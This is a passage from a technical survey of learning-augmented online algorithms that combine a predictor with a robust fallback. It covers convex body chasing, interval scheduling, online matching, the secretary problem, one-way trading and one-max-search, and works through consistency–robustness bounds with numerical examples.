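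In two dimensions, suppose the fallback stays at (0, 0), and the predictor and INTERP are both at (10, 0). Suppose also that the fallback's total cost is small enough that INTERP is not just following the predictor. The predictor then moves a distance of 1.41 to (11, 1). Ignoring its small inward step, INTERP moves 0.91 along a circle of radius 10 to about (9.96, 0.91), which leaves it 1.05 from the predictor. If the next body contains only the predictor's position, INTERP must move that 1.05 as well, for a total of 1.95, or 1.38 times the distance the predictor moved. A switching policy that had gone back to the fallback would have moved 10 to return and 11.05 to rejoin the predictor.

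The factor of √2 comes from splitting the predictor's movement into two perpendicular parts. When the predictor moves, INTERP incurs the cost of the sideways part at once, and the outward part adds to the gap that it may have to close later. For short steps, these parts are the legs of a right-angled triangle whose hypotenuse is the predictor's movement, so their combined length is at most √2 times that movement. If the predictor moves directly away from the fallback, INTERP can wait and cover that distance only once, at the end. The inward steps and the fallback's costs add at most ε to the factor, so the consistency is √2 + ε.

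The same inward steps also make INTERP robust. At ε = 1, each unit of cost that the predictor incurs brings INTERP 0.25 closer to the fallback. From a distance of 10, INTERP reaches a stationary fallback once the predictor has incurred a cost of 40, and INTERP's own cost on the way is at most 1.25 × 40 = 50. The distance when the inward steps begin is limited because INTERP follows the predictor outright only while the predictor's total cost is at most 4/ε times the fallback's. The robustness is O(C/ε²) because the initial distance contributes one factor of 1/ε and the slow return contributes another.

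The table compares the proven bounds in Euclidean space.

| ε | SWITCH: cost relative to predictor | SWITCH: cost relative to fallback | INTERP: cost relative to predictor | INTERP: cost relative to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.13 | 53.5 | 2.41 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 165 | 1.91 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 3.10 | 3,365 | 1.51 | 1,742 |

INTERP has the better bound in every column, though its bounds against the fallback are very large for small ε. Its advantage also depends on the norm, because the general theorem replaces √2 with a constant that describes the geometry of the space. This constant is 3 when distance is either the sum of the coordinate changes or the largest of them, so in those norms INTERP's guarantee is no better than SWITCH's.

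### When the two algorithms stay close together

BDINTERP, a variant for problems in which the predictor's and the fallback's decisions are never more than D apart, reaches a consistency of 1 + ε in any norm. It keeps the same relative position between the two decisions, rather than the same distance from the fallback, and then takes a small step towards the fallback.

Suppose BDINTERP is halfway between the two decisions in the earlier example, at (5, 0). When the predictor moves to (11, 1), BDINTERP moves to (5.5, 0.5), again before the inward step. BDINTERP moves a distance of 0.71, and its gap to the predictor grows by 0.52. The sum is 1.23, less than the 1.41 that the predictor moved. In general, when the predictor moves, a policy with weight ν on the predictor moves ν times as far, and its gap to the predictor grows by at most 1 − ν times the predictor's movement, so the sum never exceeds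 that movement.

Keeping a fixed share has a drawback, which is that a predictor that runs away drags the policy with it. The limit D contains the damage. Each unit that the predictor spends lowers the weight by at least ε/(4D), so BDINTERP is back at the fallback once the predictor has spent 4D/ε. Its total cost is at most

4(1 + ε)/ε · (the fallback's cost) + D + 4D/ε.

With D = 2 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 12 times the fallback's cost plus 18. Christianson and colleagues assume that the fallback's cost is at least 1, which lets them express the whole bound as a robustness of O(CD/ε). On a long run where the fallback's cost is large, the additive 18 hardly matters.

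### Reaching 1 + ε without a distance limit

Christianson and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether a policy could have a consistency of 1 + ε and finite robustness without the limit D, and whether the robustness could be as low as O(d/ε). Christianson, Shen and Wierman (2023), in *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, answered the first question with a randomised algorithm, DART, which follows the predictor with probability λ and the fallback otherwise. When the fallback's total cost is small relative to the predictor's, DART lowers λ in proportion to the predictor's latest cost divided by the distance between the two decisions.

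In a convex problem, DART can replace its random choice with the average position, with weight λ on the predictor, without raising the expected cost. The resulting deterministic policy has consistency 1 + ε in any norm, and its robustness is at most d times a factor that grows exponentially with 1/ε.

The exponential comes from how slowly the weight falls when the predictor keeps moving away from the fallback. Suppose the fallback stays still while the predictor starts 1 unit away and moves 1 unit farther at each step. The weight falls by ε/4 at the first step, ε/8 at the second, ε/12 at the third, and so on. The total fall is ε/4 times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically, so the number of steps needed to bring the weight to zero grows exponentially in 1/ε. Starting from λ = 1, the weight reaches zero after 31 steps at ε = 1, 1,674 steps at ε = 0.5, and almost 5 million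 steps at ε = 0.25.

In some norms, no policy can avoid this tradeoff. The 2023 paper constructs a problem in which the number of dimensions is proportional to 1/ε and distance is a weighted sum of the changes in the coordinates. Every policy with consistency 1 + ε on this problem has robustness exponential in 1/ε, so a robustness of O(d/ε) is impossible in general. The paper leaves the Euclidean case open, where an averaging policy may still achieve consistency near 1 with a much smaller robustness.

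Robustness can never be below the best competitive ratio achievable without predictions, and Christianson's 2026 result shows that this ratio grows in proportion to the dimension d in every norm. INTERP's Euclidean robustness of O(d/ε²) therefore has the best possible dependence on d, and only its dependence on ε could be improved.

### Nested bodies and a fixed threshold

A switching policy can go below 3 if the problem has more structure. When the bodies are nested, meaning each Kₜ lies inside the one before, a single switch at a fixed threshold is enough. Nested bodies arise, for example, when each new measurement rules out some values of an unknown quantity and the decision must be one of the remaining values.

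Suppose the bodies lie in d-dimensional Euclidean space, and a ball of radius r contains both the first body and the starting point. The fallback always moves to the Steiner point of the current body, a kind of centre found by averaging the body's furthest points over all directions. Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2019 that the Steiner point moves by at most rd in total over a nested sequence, however many bodies arrive.

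NESTEDSWITCH, the rule that Christianson and colleagues propose for this problem, follows the predictor until the predictor's total cost, multiplied by ε, reaches r(d + 2). It then uses the fallback for the rest of the run. The rule checks this total, including the cost of the predictor's latest move, before copying that move, so it never incurs the cost of the move that crosses the threshold.

Both guarantees follow from the size of the threshold. Crossing to the fallback costs at most 2r, because both positions are in the ball, and following it from then on costs at most rd. Leaving the predictor therefore costs at most F = r(d + 2) in total. The predictor's cost is at least F/ε at the switch, so F is at most ε times that cost, and the policy pays at most 1 + ε times as much as the predictor. Before the switch the policy has paid less than F/ε, so its total cost is at most

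F/ε + F = (1 + 1/ε) · r(d + 2).

If the policy never switches, its cost equals the predictor's, which is less than F/ε. If it switches at the first step, its cost is at most r(d + 1), and both bounds still hold. Christianson and colleagues assume that the optimal cost is at least 1, so the bound on the total cost also bounds the competitive ratio.

With d = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.5, F is 10 and the policy leaves the predictor when its cost reaches 20. The consistency is 1.5, and the robustness is 3 × 10 = 30. The fallback alone would never cost more than 9, so the designer accepts a worst case about three times as high for the chance to follow a good predictor. BDINTERP has the same consistency, but its robustness bound is 12 × 9 + 18 = 126.

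This rule escapes the limit of 3 because its nested bodies lie inside a ball, where a crossing is never longer than 2r. A policy can wait until the predictor has moved so far in total that one crossing adds little to that distance. Nesting alone is not enough, because the bodies in the lower-bound proof are also nested, with each adding a constraint to the one before. The first of those bodies is unbounded, so the predictor can drift arbitrarily far and the crossing gets longer as it does.

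The ball is also why a fixed threshold on accumulated cost can work here, although the doubling combiner needed growing budgets. The optimum never exceeds r(d + 1), however long the run, because the fallback can always achieve that. An optimal predictor therefore never reaches the threshold for any ε up to 1, and any predictor that reaches it has accumulated more cost than the fallback would have.

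The same proof works whenever the designer knows in advance an upper bound F on the cost of switching to the fallback and following it to the end. Switching when the predictor's cost reaches F/ε gives a consistency of 1 + ε and a total cost of at most (1 + 1/ε)F. This bound is less useful the further F lies above the optimum. For a data centre whose fallback costs at most 5 an hour for 1,000 hours, F is about 5,000. At ε = 0.5, the policy would keep following a bad predictor until it had cost 10,000, and the total could reach 15,000. If the optimum were 1,000, the ratio could reach 15, three times the worst ratio of the fallback alone. If the data centre had no closing date, F would be infinite and the policy would never switch.

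## Switching once when decisions cannot be undone, 2023 to 2026

NESTEDSWITCH can wait before leaving a poor predictor because it can always move to the fallback's position at a known cost. Some decisions, however, cannot be undone. An employer with one vacancy cannot hire a better candidate who applies after the job is filled, and a machine that must finish every job it starts cannot drop a one-hour job when a ten-hour job arrives. Following bad advice for one more step may then block the best opportunity of the whole run.

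In interval scheduling, a simple example, a machine runs one job at a time. Each job has a fixed start and end, and the operator must permanently accept or reject it when it arrives. The reward is the total length of the accepted jobs. Let k be the length of the longest job and Δ the ratio of k to the length of the shortest. The greedy rule accepts every job that arrives when the machine is free. While an accepted job of length l is running, an optimal schedule can start jobs with a total length of at most l + k, so the greedy rule's competitive ratio (here the optimal reward divided by the algorithm's reward) is at most Δ + 1. No deterministic rule has a ratio that stays bounded as Δ grows.

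### Following the advice until it is proved wrong

*A Switching Framework for Online Interval Scheduling with Predictions* (Antoniadis, Shahheidar and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) adds one bit of advice to each job: accept or reject. Its basic rule, Trust-and-Switch, follows the advice and tests it at every arrival. The test computes the largest total length obtainable from the jobs seen so far that end no later than the last advised job, or no later than the present if the machine is idle. If that exceeds the total for the advised jobs, or if two advised jobs overlap, the advice cannot be optimal. The rule then finishes any job in progress and uses the fallback for the rest of the run.

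Suppose the advice is to reject a job that runs from hour 0 to hour 10 and to accept one from hour 2 to hour 8. At hour 2 this may still be right, because another long job might start at hour 8. But if the next job arrives only at hour 11, the rejected job would have earned 10 hours and the accepted one earned 6, so the rule switches.

A failed test is conclusive. Replacing the advised jobs up to that point with the better set leaves room for every later advised job, so it improves the whole schedule. Perfect advice therefore never fails the test, and the rule is 1-consistent. For any advice, if the fallback has competitive ratio θ, then

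OPT ≤ θ·ALG + 2k,

where ALG is the rule's own reward. Suppose an advised job is still running when the test fails. The advice passed the test when that job arrived, so the optimum can have gained only from jobs that fit inside the running one, which total at most k, and from one job under way when it ends, which adds at most another k. On a long run this additive loss hardly matters. With k = 10 hours, it is 20 hours out of perhaps 8,000 in a year.

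Trust-and-Switch has the same weakness as the 2021 controller with a tiny σ. If the advice wastes a single hour on the first day and is perfect afterwards, Trust-and-Switch still uses the fallback for the rest of the year. A variant could wait until the proven shortfall exceeded σ hours before switching. By the same argument, it would still be 1-consistent, and σ would be added to the 2k.

### Accepting long jobs against the advice

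SemiTrust-and-Switch reduces the additive loss. Until it switches, it accepts every advised job and also any job longer than a preset length τ that finds the machine free. A job it turns away while idle is therefore never longer than τ, and the guarantee becomes

OPT ≤ max(θ, Δ + 1)·ALG + τ.

This worsens the consistency to 1 + k/τ, because a long job accepted against perfect advice can displace up to k hours more than its own length. With k = 10 and τ = 5, the additive loss falls from 20 hours to 5, but the rule may achieve only a third of the optimum when the advice is perfect. The tradeoff is poor on a long run but makes more sense on a short one, because a bound with an additive loss of 20 hours guarantees nothing if the optimum is 12 hours.

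The comparison is clearest when jobs have only two lengths. Antoniadis and colleagues show that the greedy rule's ratio is then max(Δ, 2), and that Trust-and-Switch satisfies OPT ≤ max(θ, 2)·ALG + k. SemiTrust-and-Switch behaves the same for every τ between the two lengths, so it achieves its best additive loss and its best consistency at the same time. The table shows the guarantees for jobs of 1 and 10 hours, with the greedy rule as the fallback.

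| Rule | OPT/ALG with perfect advice, at most | OPT with any advice, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy alone | 10 | 10·ALG |
| SemiTrust-and-Switch | 2 | 11·ALG + 1 |
| Trust-and-Switch | 1 | 10·ALG + 10 |

Lower bounds show that little improvement is possible for deterministic rules, even with a full forecast of every job. A rule with consistency below 1 + (⌈Δ⌉ − 1)/Δ, which is 1.9 here, must have OPT ≥ Δ·ALG + k on some input. In the proof, a ten-hour job arrives first, and the forecast shows nine one-hour jobs inside it, followed by another ten-hour job that overlaps its end. If the rule accepts the first job, the forecast comes true and the rule earns 10 hours instead of 19. If it rejects the job, it loses those 10 hours, and the adversary then departs from the forecast, offering one-hour jobs one at a time. As soon as the rule accepts one, an overlapping ten-hour job arrives. If the rule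 keeps rejecting them to wait for a long job, it misses a hundred short ones. Trust-and-Switch matches this bound exactly when jobs have only two lengths and Δ is at least 2.

A similar argument shows that any rule with a guarantee better than Δ·ALG + k/Δ cannot have consistency better than Δ. The guarantee of SemiTrust-and-Switch has the same additive term but a factor of Δ + 1 instead of Δ. A gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for jobs of many different lengths.

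Randomised fallbacks avoid these limits because the adversary cannot know the outcome of a coin toss in advance. For two lengths, Trust-and-Switch with a randomised algorithm from 1994 guarantees that OPT is at most twice its expected reward plus k, however large Δ is.

(The two-length bound depends on a detail. The published definition gives the fallback only the jobs that arrive after the switch, but the proof needs it to decide on the job that exposed the error as well. If the advice is to reject two ten-hour jobs in a row, the test fails when the second arrives, and skipping that job too would lose 20 hours instead of 10.)

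### Merging the two policies at random

The same paper offers SmoothMerge for advice that is only partly wrong. It simulates the advice and the greedy rule side by side and does what they agree on, provided the machine is free. When only the advice would accept a job, it accepts with probability p_t, and when only the greedy rule would, with probability p_g. Let η be the fraction of the optimum that following the advice would lose. The expected reward is at least the larger of

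(1 − η)·p_t(1 − p_g)·OPT and p_g(1 − p_t)/(1 − p_t·p_g) · GREEDY.

With both probabilities at one half, the guarantees are (1 − η)/4 of the optimum and a third of the greedy rule's reward. The first guarantee falls gradually as the advice gets worse, rather than collapsing after a single mistake. With perfect advice, however, it is only a quarter of what Trust-and-Switch earns.

Tossing a fair coin once at the start, then following the advice throughout on heads and the greedy rule on tails, gives a better guarantee. The expected reward is at least (1 − η)/2 of the optimum and at least half of the greedy rule's reward. For every choice of p_t and p_g, a coin that selects the advice with probability p_t(1 − p_g) is at least as good on both counts. Bad advice can at worst earn nothing here, so a coin toss preserves a fixed share of the fallback's reward, whereas in ski rental it gave no protection.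 This makes it the natural benchmark for any mixture in a problem with rewards.

Antoniadis and colleagues tested SmoothMerge on two logs from parallel computers, one from NASA with 18,065 jobs and one called CTC-SP2 with 77,205. The longest jobs are 62,643 and 71,998 times as long as the shortest, so the greedy rule's worst-case bound is too weak to be useful here. To create faulty advice, they moved randomly chosen jobs to the end of the timeline, where they all overlap, and computed the optimal schedule for the altered input. They tried 1,000 levels of disturbance and averaged 50 runs for each piece of advice. SmoothMerge's performance declined gradually, and it did better than blindly following the advice once the errors were large. The tests did not include either switching rule or the coin toss, so they do not show that SmoothMerge is the best choice.

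### Testing a forecast on the first arrivals

Trust-and-Switch stops following the prediction at the first proof of error, however small. In online matching, an algorithm can measure how bad a forecast is before deciding whether to trust it, but only if the arrivals come in random order.

Suppose a website has n advertisements, each to be shown once, and n visitors who arrive one by one. Each visitor suits certain advertisements, and the site must immediately choose one of these or show nothing. In this area, the ratio is the algorithm's reward divided by the optimal reward, so 1 is perfect and lower is worse. Without advice, the best possible ratio is 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 if an adversary sets the order of arrival, and the best known is 0.696 if the order is random.

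*Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2024) proves that when visitors arrive in adversarial order, no 1-consistent algorithm can have a robustness above 1/2. Suppose each of the first n/2 visitors suits two advertisements, one from group A and one from group B. The later visitors all need advertisements from the same group, and the advice predicts which one. A 1-consistent algorithm must save the predicted group and use up the other. If the advice is wrong, the algorithm discovers this at visitor n/2 + 1, when the advertisements the remaining visitors need are all gone. Switching at that point gains nothing, and the algorithm ends with half of the possible matches. More generally, a (1 − α)-consistent algorithm cannot have a robustness above 1/2 + α.

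Random arrival order prevents the adversary from concentrating the forecast's errors late in the sequence. TestAndMatch receives a forecast of how many visitors of each type will come, where a visitor's type is the set of advertisements suitable for them. It computes the best matching for the forecast and follows it for an initial sample of visitors. It uses this sample to estimate the L₁ distance between the forecast and true shares of each type, which is the sum of the absolute differences. If the estimate is small enough, it follows the forecast to the end. Otherwise, it uses a fallback with ratio β for all remaining visitors.

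If the distance is L, then nL/2 visitors are not accounted for by the forecast, and each reduces the number of matches by at most one. Following a forecast of n̂ matches therefore gives at least n̂ − nL/2 matches. This is at least βn when L is at most 2(n̂/n − β), so the algorithm uses that value, less a margin ε for errors in the estimate, as its threshold. With β = 0.696 and a forecast that everyone will be matched, the threshold before subtracting the margin is 0.608, which corresponds to a forecast that is wrong about 30% of the visitors. If the forecast is wrong about 10%, following it still gives at least 90% of the predicted matches.

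Testing loses few matches when the sample is a small part of the run, because each match made during the test prevents at most one later match. TestAndMatch is therefore 1-consistent and has a robustness close to β, apart from a small chance that the test fails. It achieves both without knowing the forecast's quality, which a coin toss between following and ignoring the forecast cannot do.

When there are many forecast types, the sample is small only in theory. Its size is of order r·log(1/δ)/(ε²·√(log r)), where r is the number of types and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ε = 0.304 (half the limit), δ = 0.001 and a hidden constant of 1, the test needs about 3,500 visitors for 100 types, or 0.35% of a million. For a million types, it would need about 20 million visitors, 20 times the number available. Choo and colleagues suggest grouping similar types for this reason. They also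 note that the estimator in their theorem has no practical implementation, and their experiments use a simpler one.

Burathep, Erlebach and Moses (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Matching in the Random Arrival Order Model*, found that the 2024 proof tacitly assumes that every visitor can be matched. If only 60% can be, TestAndMatch ignores even a perfect forecast, because 0.6 is below β. Their version changes the limit to 2(n̂/n)·(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 0.215 in this case, and achieves a consistency of 1 − o(1) and a robustness of β − o(1) whenever the forecast predicts matches for at least some fixed fraction of visitors. If the forecast predicts a match for everyone, the new limit is 0.36 instead of 0.608, which is stricter because unforeseen visitors can also raise the optimum.

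### Splitting visitors instead of switching

For adversarial order, Choo, Jin and Shin (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching*, do better than a coin toss by blending. They let the algorithm divide each visitor among several advertisements, a good model when each advertiser has a large budget and each visitor uses little of it. Their algorithm PAW first assigns the visitor to the advised advertisement until that advertisement is a fraction λ full. It then spreads whatever is left of the visitor over the emptiest suitable advertisements. The guarantees are

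robustness 1 − (1 − λ + λ²/2)·e^(λ−1) and consistency 1 − (1 − λ)·e^(λ−1),

with consistency measured against the advice. At λ = 0.8 these are 0.574 and 0.836. A coin toss between the advice and the best algorithm without advice, set to the same robustness, has a consistency of 0.793. At λ = 1, PAW has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1/2, the limit from the two-group example.

When advertisements have different values, a related algorithm, LAB, reaches a consistency of 0.894 with a robustness of 0.329. A coin toss with the same robustness has a consistency of 0.809. *Consistency-Robustness Tradeoffs for Online Bipartite Allocation with Multiple Stages* (2026) improves on LAB with a consistency of 1 + R + ln(1 − R) for any robustness R up to 1 − 1/e, which is 0.930 at R = 0.329. All these algorithms keep some of each advertisement's capacity in reserve while the advice is unproven.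 A site cannot do this if it must assign each advertisement whole to a single visitor.

### One position, one decision

The secretary problem is the extreme case, with a single irrevocable choice. Candidates arrive in random order, and the employer learns each candidate's value at the interview and must then hire or reject them. With arrival times spread evenly from 0 to 1, Dynkin's 1963 rule is to reject everyone before time 1/e and then hire the first candidate better than all earlier ones. The hire's expected value is at least 1/e ≈ 0.368 of the best candidate's value, and no rule without forecasts can guarantee more.

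Fujii and Yoshida (2023), in *The Secretary Problem with Predictions*, give the employer a forecast of every candidate's value. Their rule waits for the candidate with the highest forecast. If it meets anyone whose forecast is wrong by more than 64.6% of the true value, it abandons the forecasts and uses Dynkin's rule with an earlier cut-off time, 0.313. Unlike the 2021 controller, this rule looks at each error separately, so any number of moderate errors leaves it in place. If ε is the largest relative error, the rule guarantees a ratio of

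max{0.215, (1 − ε)/(1 + ε)}.

Forecasts that are all within 20% therefore give at least two thirds of the best value. The threshold follows the same principle as in TestAndMatch. At ε = 0.646, following the forecasts guarantees only (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) = 0.215 of the best value, which the switching rule can guarantee anyway.

Protection against bad forecasts barely weakens the guarantee in random-order matching, but in the secretary problem it brings the worst case below 0.368. Choo and Ling (2024), in *A short note about the learning-augmented secretary problem*, prove that no 1-consistent rule can guarantee more than about 1/3. They use three candidates, one with a forecast well above the other two. With probability 1/3, this favourite comes first and is worth exactly the forecast amount. A 1-consistent rule must then hire the favourite immediately, even though the other two may be worth far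 more. Otherwise, one of the other two comes before the favourite, and its value leaves the employer to guess whether the remaining one is far better or far worse. That guess is right half the time, so the overall chance of success is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The employer cannot test the forecasts on a small sample, because the favourite may be in it. With more positions to fill, each decision matters less. For k hires, Fujii and Yoshida's version has a worst-case loss of order (ln k)/√k, compared with 1/√k for the best rule without forecasts.

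### What to do with the item that triggers the switch

The candidate who exposes a bad forecast may also be the best one. If that candidate arrives early and no other forecast is far off, Dynkin's rule rejects them along with everyone else before the cut-off. Karisani, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order*, randomise the decision on the top-forecast candidate after a switch, which raises the guarantee from 0.215 to 0.221. If the employer can also choose when to interview that candidate, with the other times left random, the guarantee rises to 0.262. The interview should be neither first nor last. If it is first, the employer hires an accurately forecast favourite before meeting anyone the forecasts underrated. If it is last, the employer rejects everyone else while waiting for a favourite who turns out to be overrated.

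*Constrained Online Selection with Predictions* (Beyhaghi, He and Musco, 2026) uses a simpler randomisation that works for many problems. It accepts the item with the first large error with probability p, if there is room for it, and gives only the later items to the fallback. Those items are still in random order, so the fallback's usual guarantee of 1/e applies to them. Accepting the item secures its value with probability p, and rejecting it secures at least (1 − p)/e of the best obtainable from the rest. These shares are equal at p = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, so the rule earns at least about 27% of the value still obtainable when the error appeared.

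Some value may already be lost by then. Suppose the forecasts are right about one good item but give a worthless item an even higher value. The rule waits for the worthless item, and half the time the good one arrives first and is passed over. The final guarantee is max{1/(2(e + 1)), (1 − ε)/(1 + ε)}, with a worst case of about 0.134. For a single hire this is weaker than 0.221, but it also covers hiring with quotas for each type of job, matching with a different value for each pair, and filling a knapsack when the rule may take fractions of items.

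If the rule must take whole items, the knapsack problem allows no useful switching rule. Beyhaghi and colleagues consider many small items that together exactly fill the knapsack, and an equal number of large items that each fill it alone. The forecasts give all items the same low value. A consistent rule must start collecting small items early, and after it takes one, no large item fits. One large item may be worth far more than everything else together, but the rule cannot detect the error until that item arrives, when the knapsack is usually no longer empty. Any rule that earns at least 1 − δ of the optimum with perfect forecasts therefore has a worst-case ratio of at most δ, so a rule that earns 90% with perfect forecasts can guarantee at most 10%. Tossing a coin to choose the best known fallback with probability δ already guarantees 0.178δ, and no switching rule that meets this condition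 can improve on that guarantee by more than a factor of about 5.6.

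## Predictions that are partly right and the choice of threshold, 2024 to 2026

An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm has better consistency without worse robustness. Many researchers pursued this goal without examining how their algorithms perform when a forecast is almost right. In 2024, Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that in currency trading, a Pareto-optimal algorithm with a nearly perfect forecast can do worse than an algorithm with no forecast.

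### One-way trading

In one-way trading, a trader has one dollar to change into euros. Exchange rates between 1 and a known limit M arrive one at a time, and at each rate the trader can irrevocably exchange any part of the remaining money. The trader must exchange whatever is left at the last rate. The forecast is an estimate of the highest rate, and the ratio here is the trader's income divided by the actual highest rate, so 1 is perfect.

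In the worst case the rate climbs smoothly and then collapses to 1. With M = 100, a trader without a forecast can guarantee about 27.6% of the peak. Suppose the trader accepts a guarantee of 25% in order to gain more from a correct forecast, and the forecast is 100. The best plan is to save as much as possible for the peak, exchanging on the way up only what the 25% guarantee requires. At rate p, that is a total of

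¼ · ln((p − 1)/3)

of the dollar. Just before the rate reaches 100, the trader has exchanged 87% and would end with 25 euros if the rate collapsed. If it does reach 100, the remaining 13% goes at that rate and the total is 37.5 euros.

If the rate stops at 99.9 instead, the trader exchanges the remaining 13% at a rate of 1 and ends with 25 euros. A trader without a forecast would have ended with at least 27.5. Elenter and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle in this way, however small the forecast error. Exchanging more on the way up would protect against a slight shortfall, but would worsen consistency by leaving less to exchange at the peak.

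### A jump in a price threshold

One-max-search is the same problem with an indivisible item. A seller sees prices between 1 and θ and accepts one of them, or receives 1 if they accept none. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to accept the first price of at least √θ, which guarantees at least 1/√θ of the highest price. With a forecast, the consistency c and robustness r of a Pareto-optimal rule satisfy c·r·θ = 1. For θ = 100, a seller willing to risk getting only 2% of the highest price in the worst case can therefore guarantee 50% when the forecast is exact.

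*Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) gives a rule that achieves this pair. The rule's acceptance price rises steadily with the forecast until the forecast reaches 50, where it jumps from 25.5 to 50. The table shows the seller's income after a forecast of 50 if prices rise gradually to a peak and then collapse. The last column shows the income under a later rule without the jump.

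| Actual peak | No forecast (accepts 10) | 2021 rule (accepts 50) | Smooth rule (accepts 25.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 49.9 | 10 | 1 | 25.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 25.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A forecast just 0.1 too high cuts the seller's income from 50 to 1. The rule is weakest near this one forecast. After a forecast of 80, it still accepts 50, so the peak can fall 30 short of the forecast without harm.

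These thresholds are prices, whereas the threshold σ of the 2021 controller is an amount of accumulated error. The seller does not add up errors and may not learn that the forecast was too high until the sale is over. With both kinds of threshold, behaviour jumps at one value. A peak of 50 leads to a sale but a peak of 49.9 does not, and the controller keeps using the predictor at a total error of 9.99 but drops it permanently at 10. With a tiny σ, the controller is brittle in the same sense as the 2021 selling rule.

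### Moving the jump away from the forecast

Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, show that the seller can avoid brittleness without leaving the Pareto frontier. For θ = 100 and r = 0.02, a rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when its acceptance price always lies between 2 and 50 and, for any forecast y of at least 2, also between y/2 and y. The 2021 rule goes to the top of this range at y = 50, so its acceptance price equals the forecast and leaves no room for error. The smooth rule follows a straight line, from 2 at a forecast of 2 to 50 at a forecast of 100. Its share of the peak is at least

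0.5 − 0.49 · |forecast − peak| / peak,

and never less than 0.02. An error of 10% of the peak therefore still leaves a guarantee of 45%. No Pareto-optimal rule with this robustness can have a coefficient below 0.49.

Smoothness can lower earnings in a way that the two standard measures do not show. When a forecast of 50 is exact, the smooth rule earns 25.5 and the 2021 rule earns 50, yet both have a consistency of 0.5, because consistency is a worst case over all exact forecasts. Benomar and colleagues tested both rules on Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2024. They made forecasts by mixing the true peak with the previous ten weeks' peak, and often replaced the last price with the lowest possible one. As the forecasts got worse, the 2021 rule's performance soon fell to its worst-case guarantee, while the smooth rule's declined gradually.

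Searching for a gate on a long road with a forecast of the gate's position has the same defect. A Pareto-optimal search places one of its turning points at the forecast. The searcher walks at most 3 times the distance to the gate if the forecast is right (the search's consistency), and at most 9 times in any case. Benomar and Perchet point out that if the gate is slightly beyond the forecast, the searcher turns back just short of it and ends up walking nearly 9 times the distance. To avoid this, they multiply the forecast by a random factor greater than 1. If the factor adds 10% on average, the consistency worsens from 3 to 3.2.

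Adding exactly 10% every time also gives a consistency of 3.2. By their formulas, if the gate is 5% beyond the forecast, the searcher then travels 3.1 times the optimal distance, compared with an expected 6.3 times for the random margin. If the gate is 20% beyond, the figures are 8.3 and 7.5. The better choice depends on how large the errors usually are, because a fixed margin moves the jump to a place where the designer hopes no gate will be, while a random one spreads it over many places.

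### Error profiles for one-way trading

In one-way trading, a trader who wants protection against small prediction errors must give up some consistency. Elenter and colleagues let the trader decide how much by specifying a profile, which sets a required ratio for each range of actual peak prices. Their algorithm goes through the ranges from lowest to highest and finds the least money the trader must exchange to meet each requirement. If the total is more than one dollar, no trading rule can meet the profile; otherwise, the calculation also produces a rule that does. Repeating the test with scaled versions of the profile finds the best achievable profile of that shape.

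In the earlier example, the trader might ask for one ratio for all peaks from 90 to 100, and 25% everywhere else. The best achievable ratio in that range is 36.3%. At a peak of 100, the trader gives up about one euro of the 37.5, but at a peak of 99.9 the trader receives 36.2 instead of 25. This is a favourable case, because the rate cannot exceed the forecast. Elenter and colleagues also tested forecasts drawn at random between 1 and 100, with a protected range of 10% on either side. The profile rule did 20% to 50% better than the Pareto-optimal rule when the peak was below the forecast, and 10% to 20% worse when it was above. The average gain over 100 runs was 22%.

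### A separate trade-off for each forecast

A designer who sees the forecast before choosing a rule can set the trade-off between consistency and robustness for that forecast alone. Li and colleagues do this in two steps in their work on prediction-specific design. They first find the best consistency for the forecast received, subject to a robustness limit that applies to all forecasts. They then choose the most robust rule with that consistency.

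In ski rental with b = 10, if the forecast is 5 days, the κ = 0.5 rule waits until day 20 to buy, for a worst-case ratio of 2.9. Buying on day 10 costs the same if the forecast is right and has a worst-case ratio of 1.9. If the forecast is 12 days, the κ rule buys on day 5, for a ratio of 1.4 if the forecast is right and 2.8 at worst. The prediction-specific rule rents for all 12 days and buys on the 13th, lowering these ratios to 1.2 and 2.2. Li and colleagues prove that, for large b and any forecast, no rule can improve one of the prediction-specific rule's two ratios without worsening the other.

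The improvement does not extend to forecasts that are slightly wrong. If the season is forecast to last 12 days but lasts 13, the prediction-specific rule costs 22 and the κ rule costs 14. The same happens in one-max-search. For θ = 100, r = 0.02 and a forecast of 8, the smooth rule accepts a price of 4.9, which earns 62% of the peak if the forecast is right and at least 4.9% however wrong it is. The prediction-specific rule waits for 8, which raises these figures to 100% and 8%, but it misses a peak of 7.9.

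Li and colleagues therefore add a version with an error tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 and a forecast of 8, the seller accepts 7. This secures at least 78% of any peak between 7 and 9, and at least 7% of any other peak, which is the rule's robustness guarantee. A tolerance that is small compared with the range of prices does not change the best possible trade-off between the two worst-case figures.

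### Guidance that is right some of the time

A predictor can also be partly right by giving perfect advice at some steps and useless advice at others. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) models this case by giving the algorithm a suggested decision at every step. The suggestion comes from a guide with access to the whole input, but an adversary replaces it with probability β, independently at each step. The algorithm is not given β.

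Their method, called drop or trust blindly, turns an ordinary online algorithm into one that uses suggestions. At each step it tosses a coin. With probability τ it follows the suggestion, as long as the original algorithm might have made the same choice, and otherwise it lets the original algorithm decide. For caching with k slots, they apply it to the marking algorithm and prove a competitive ratio of at most

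min{ 2/(τ(1 − β)) , 2Hₖ/(1 − τβ) , k }.

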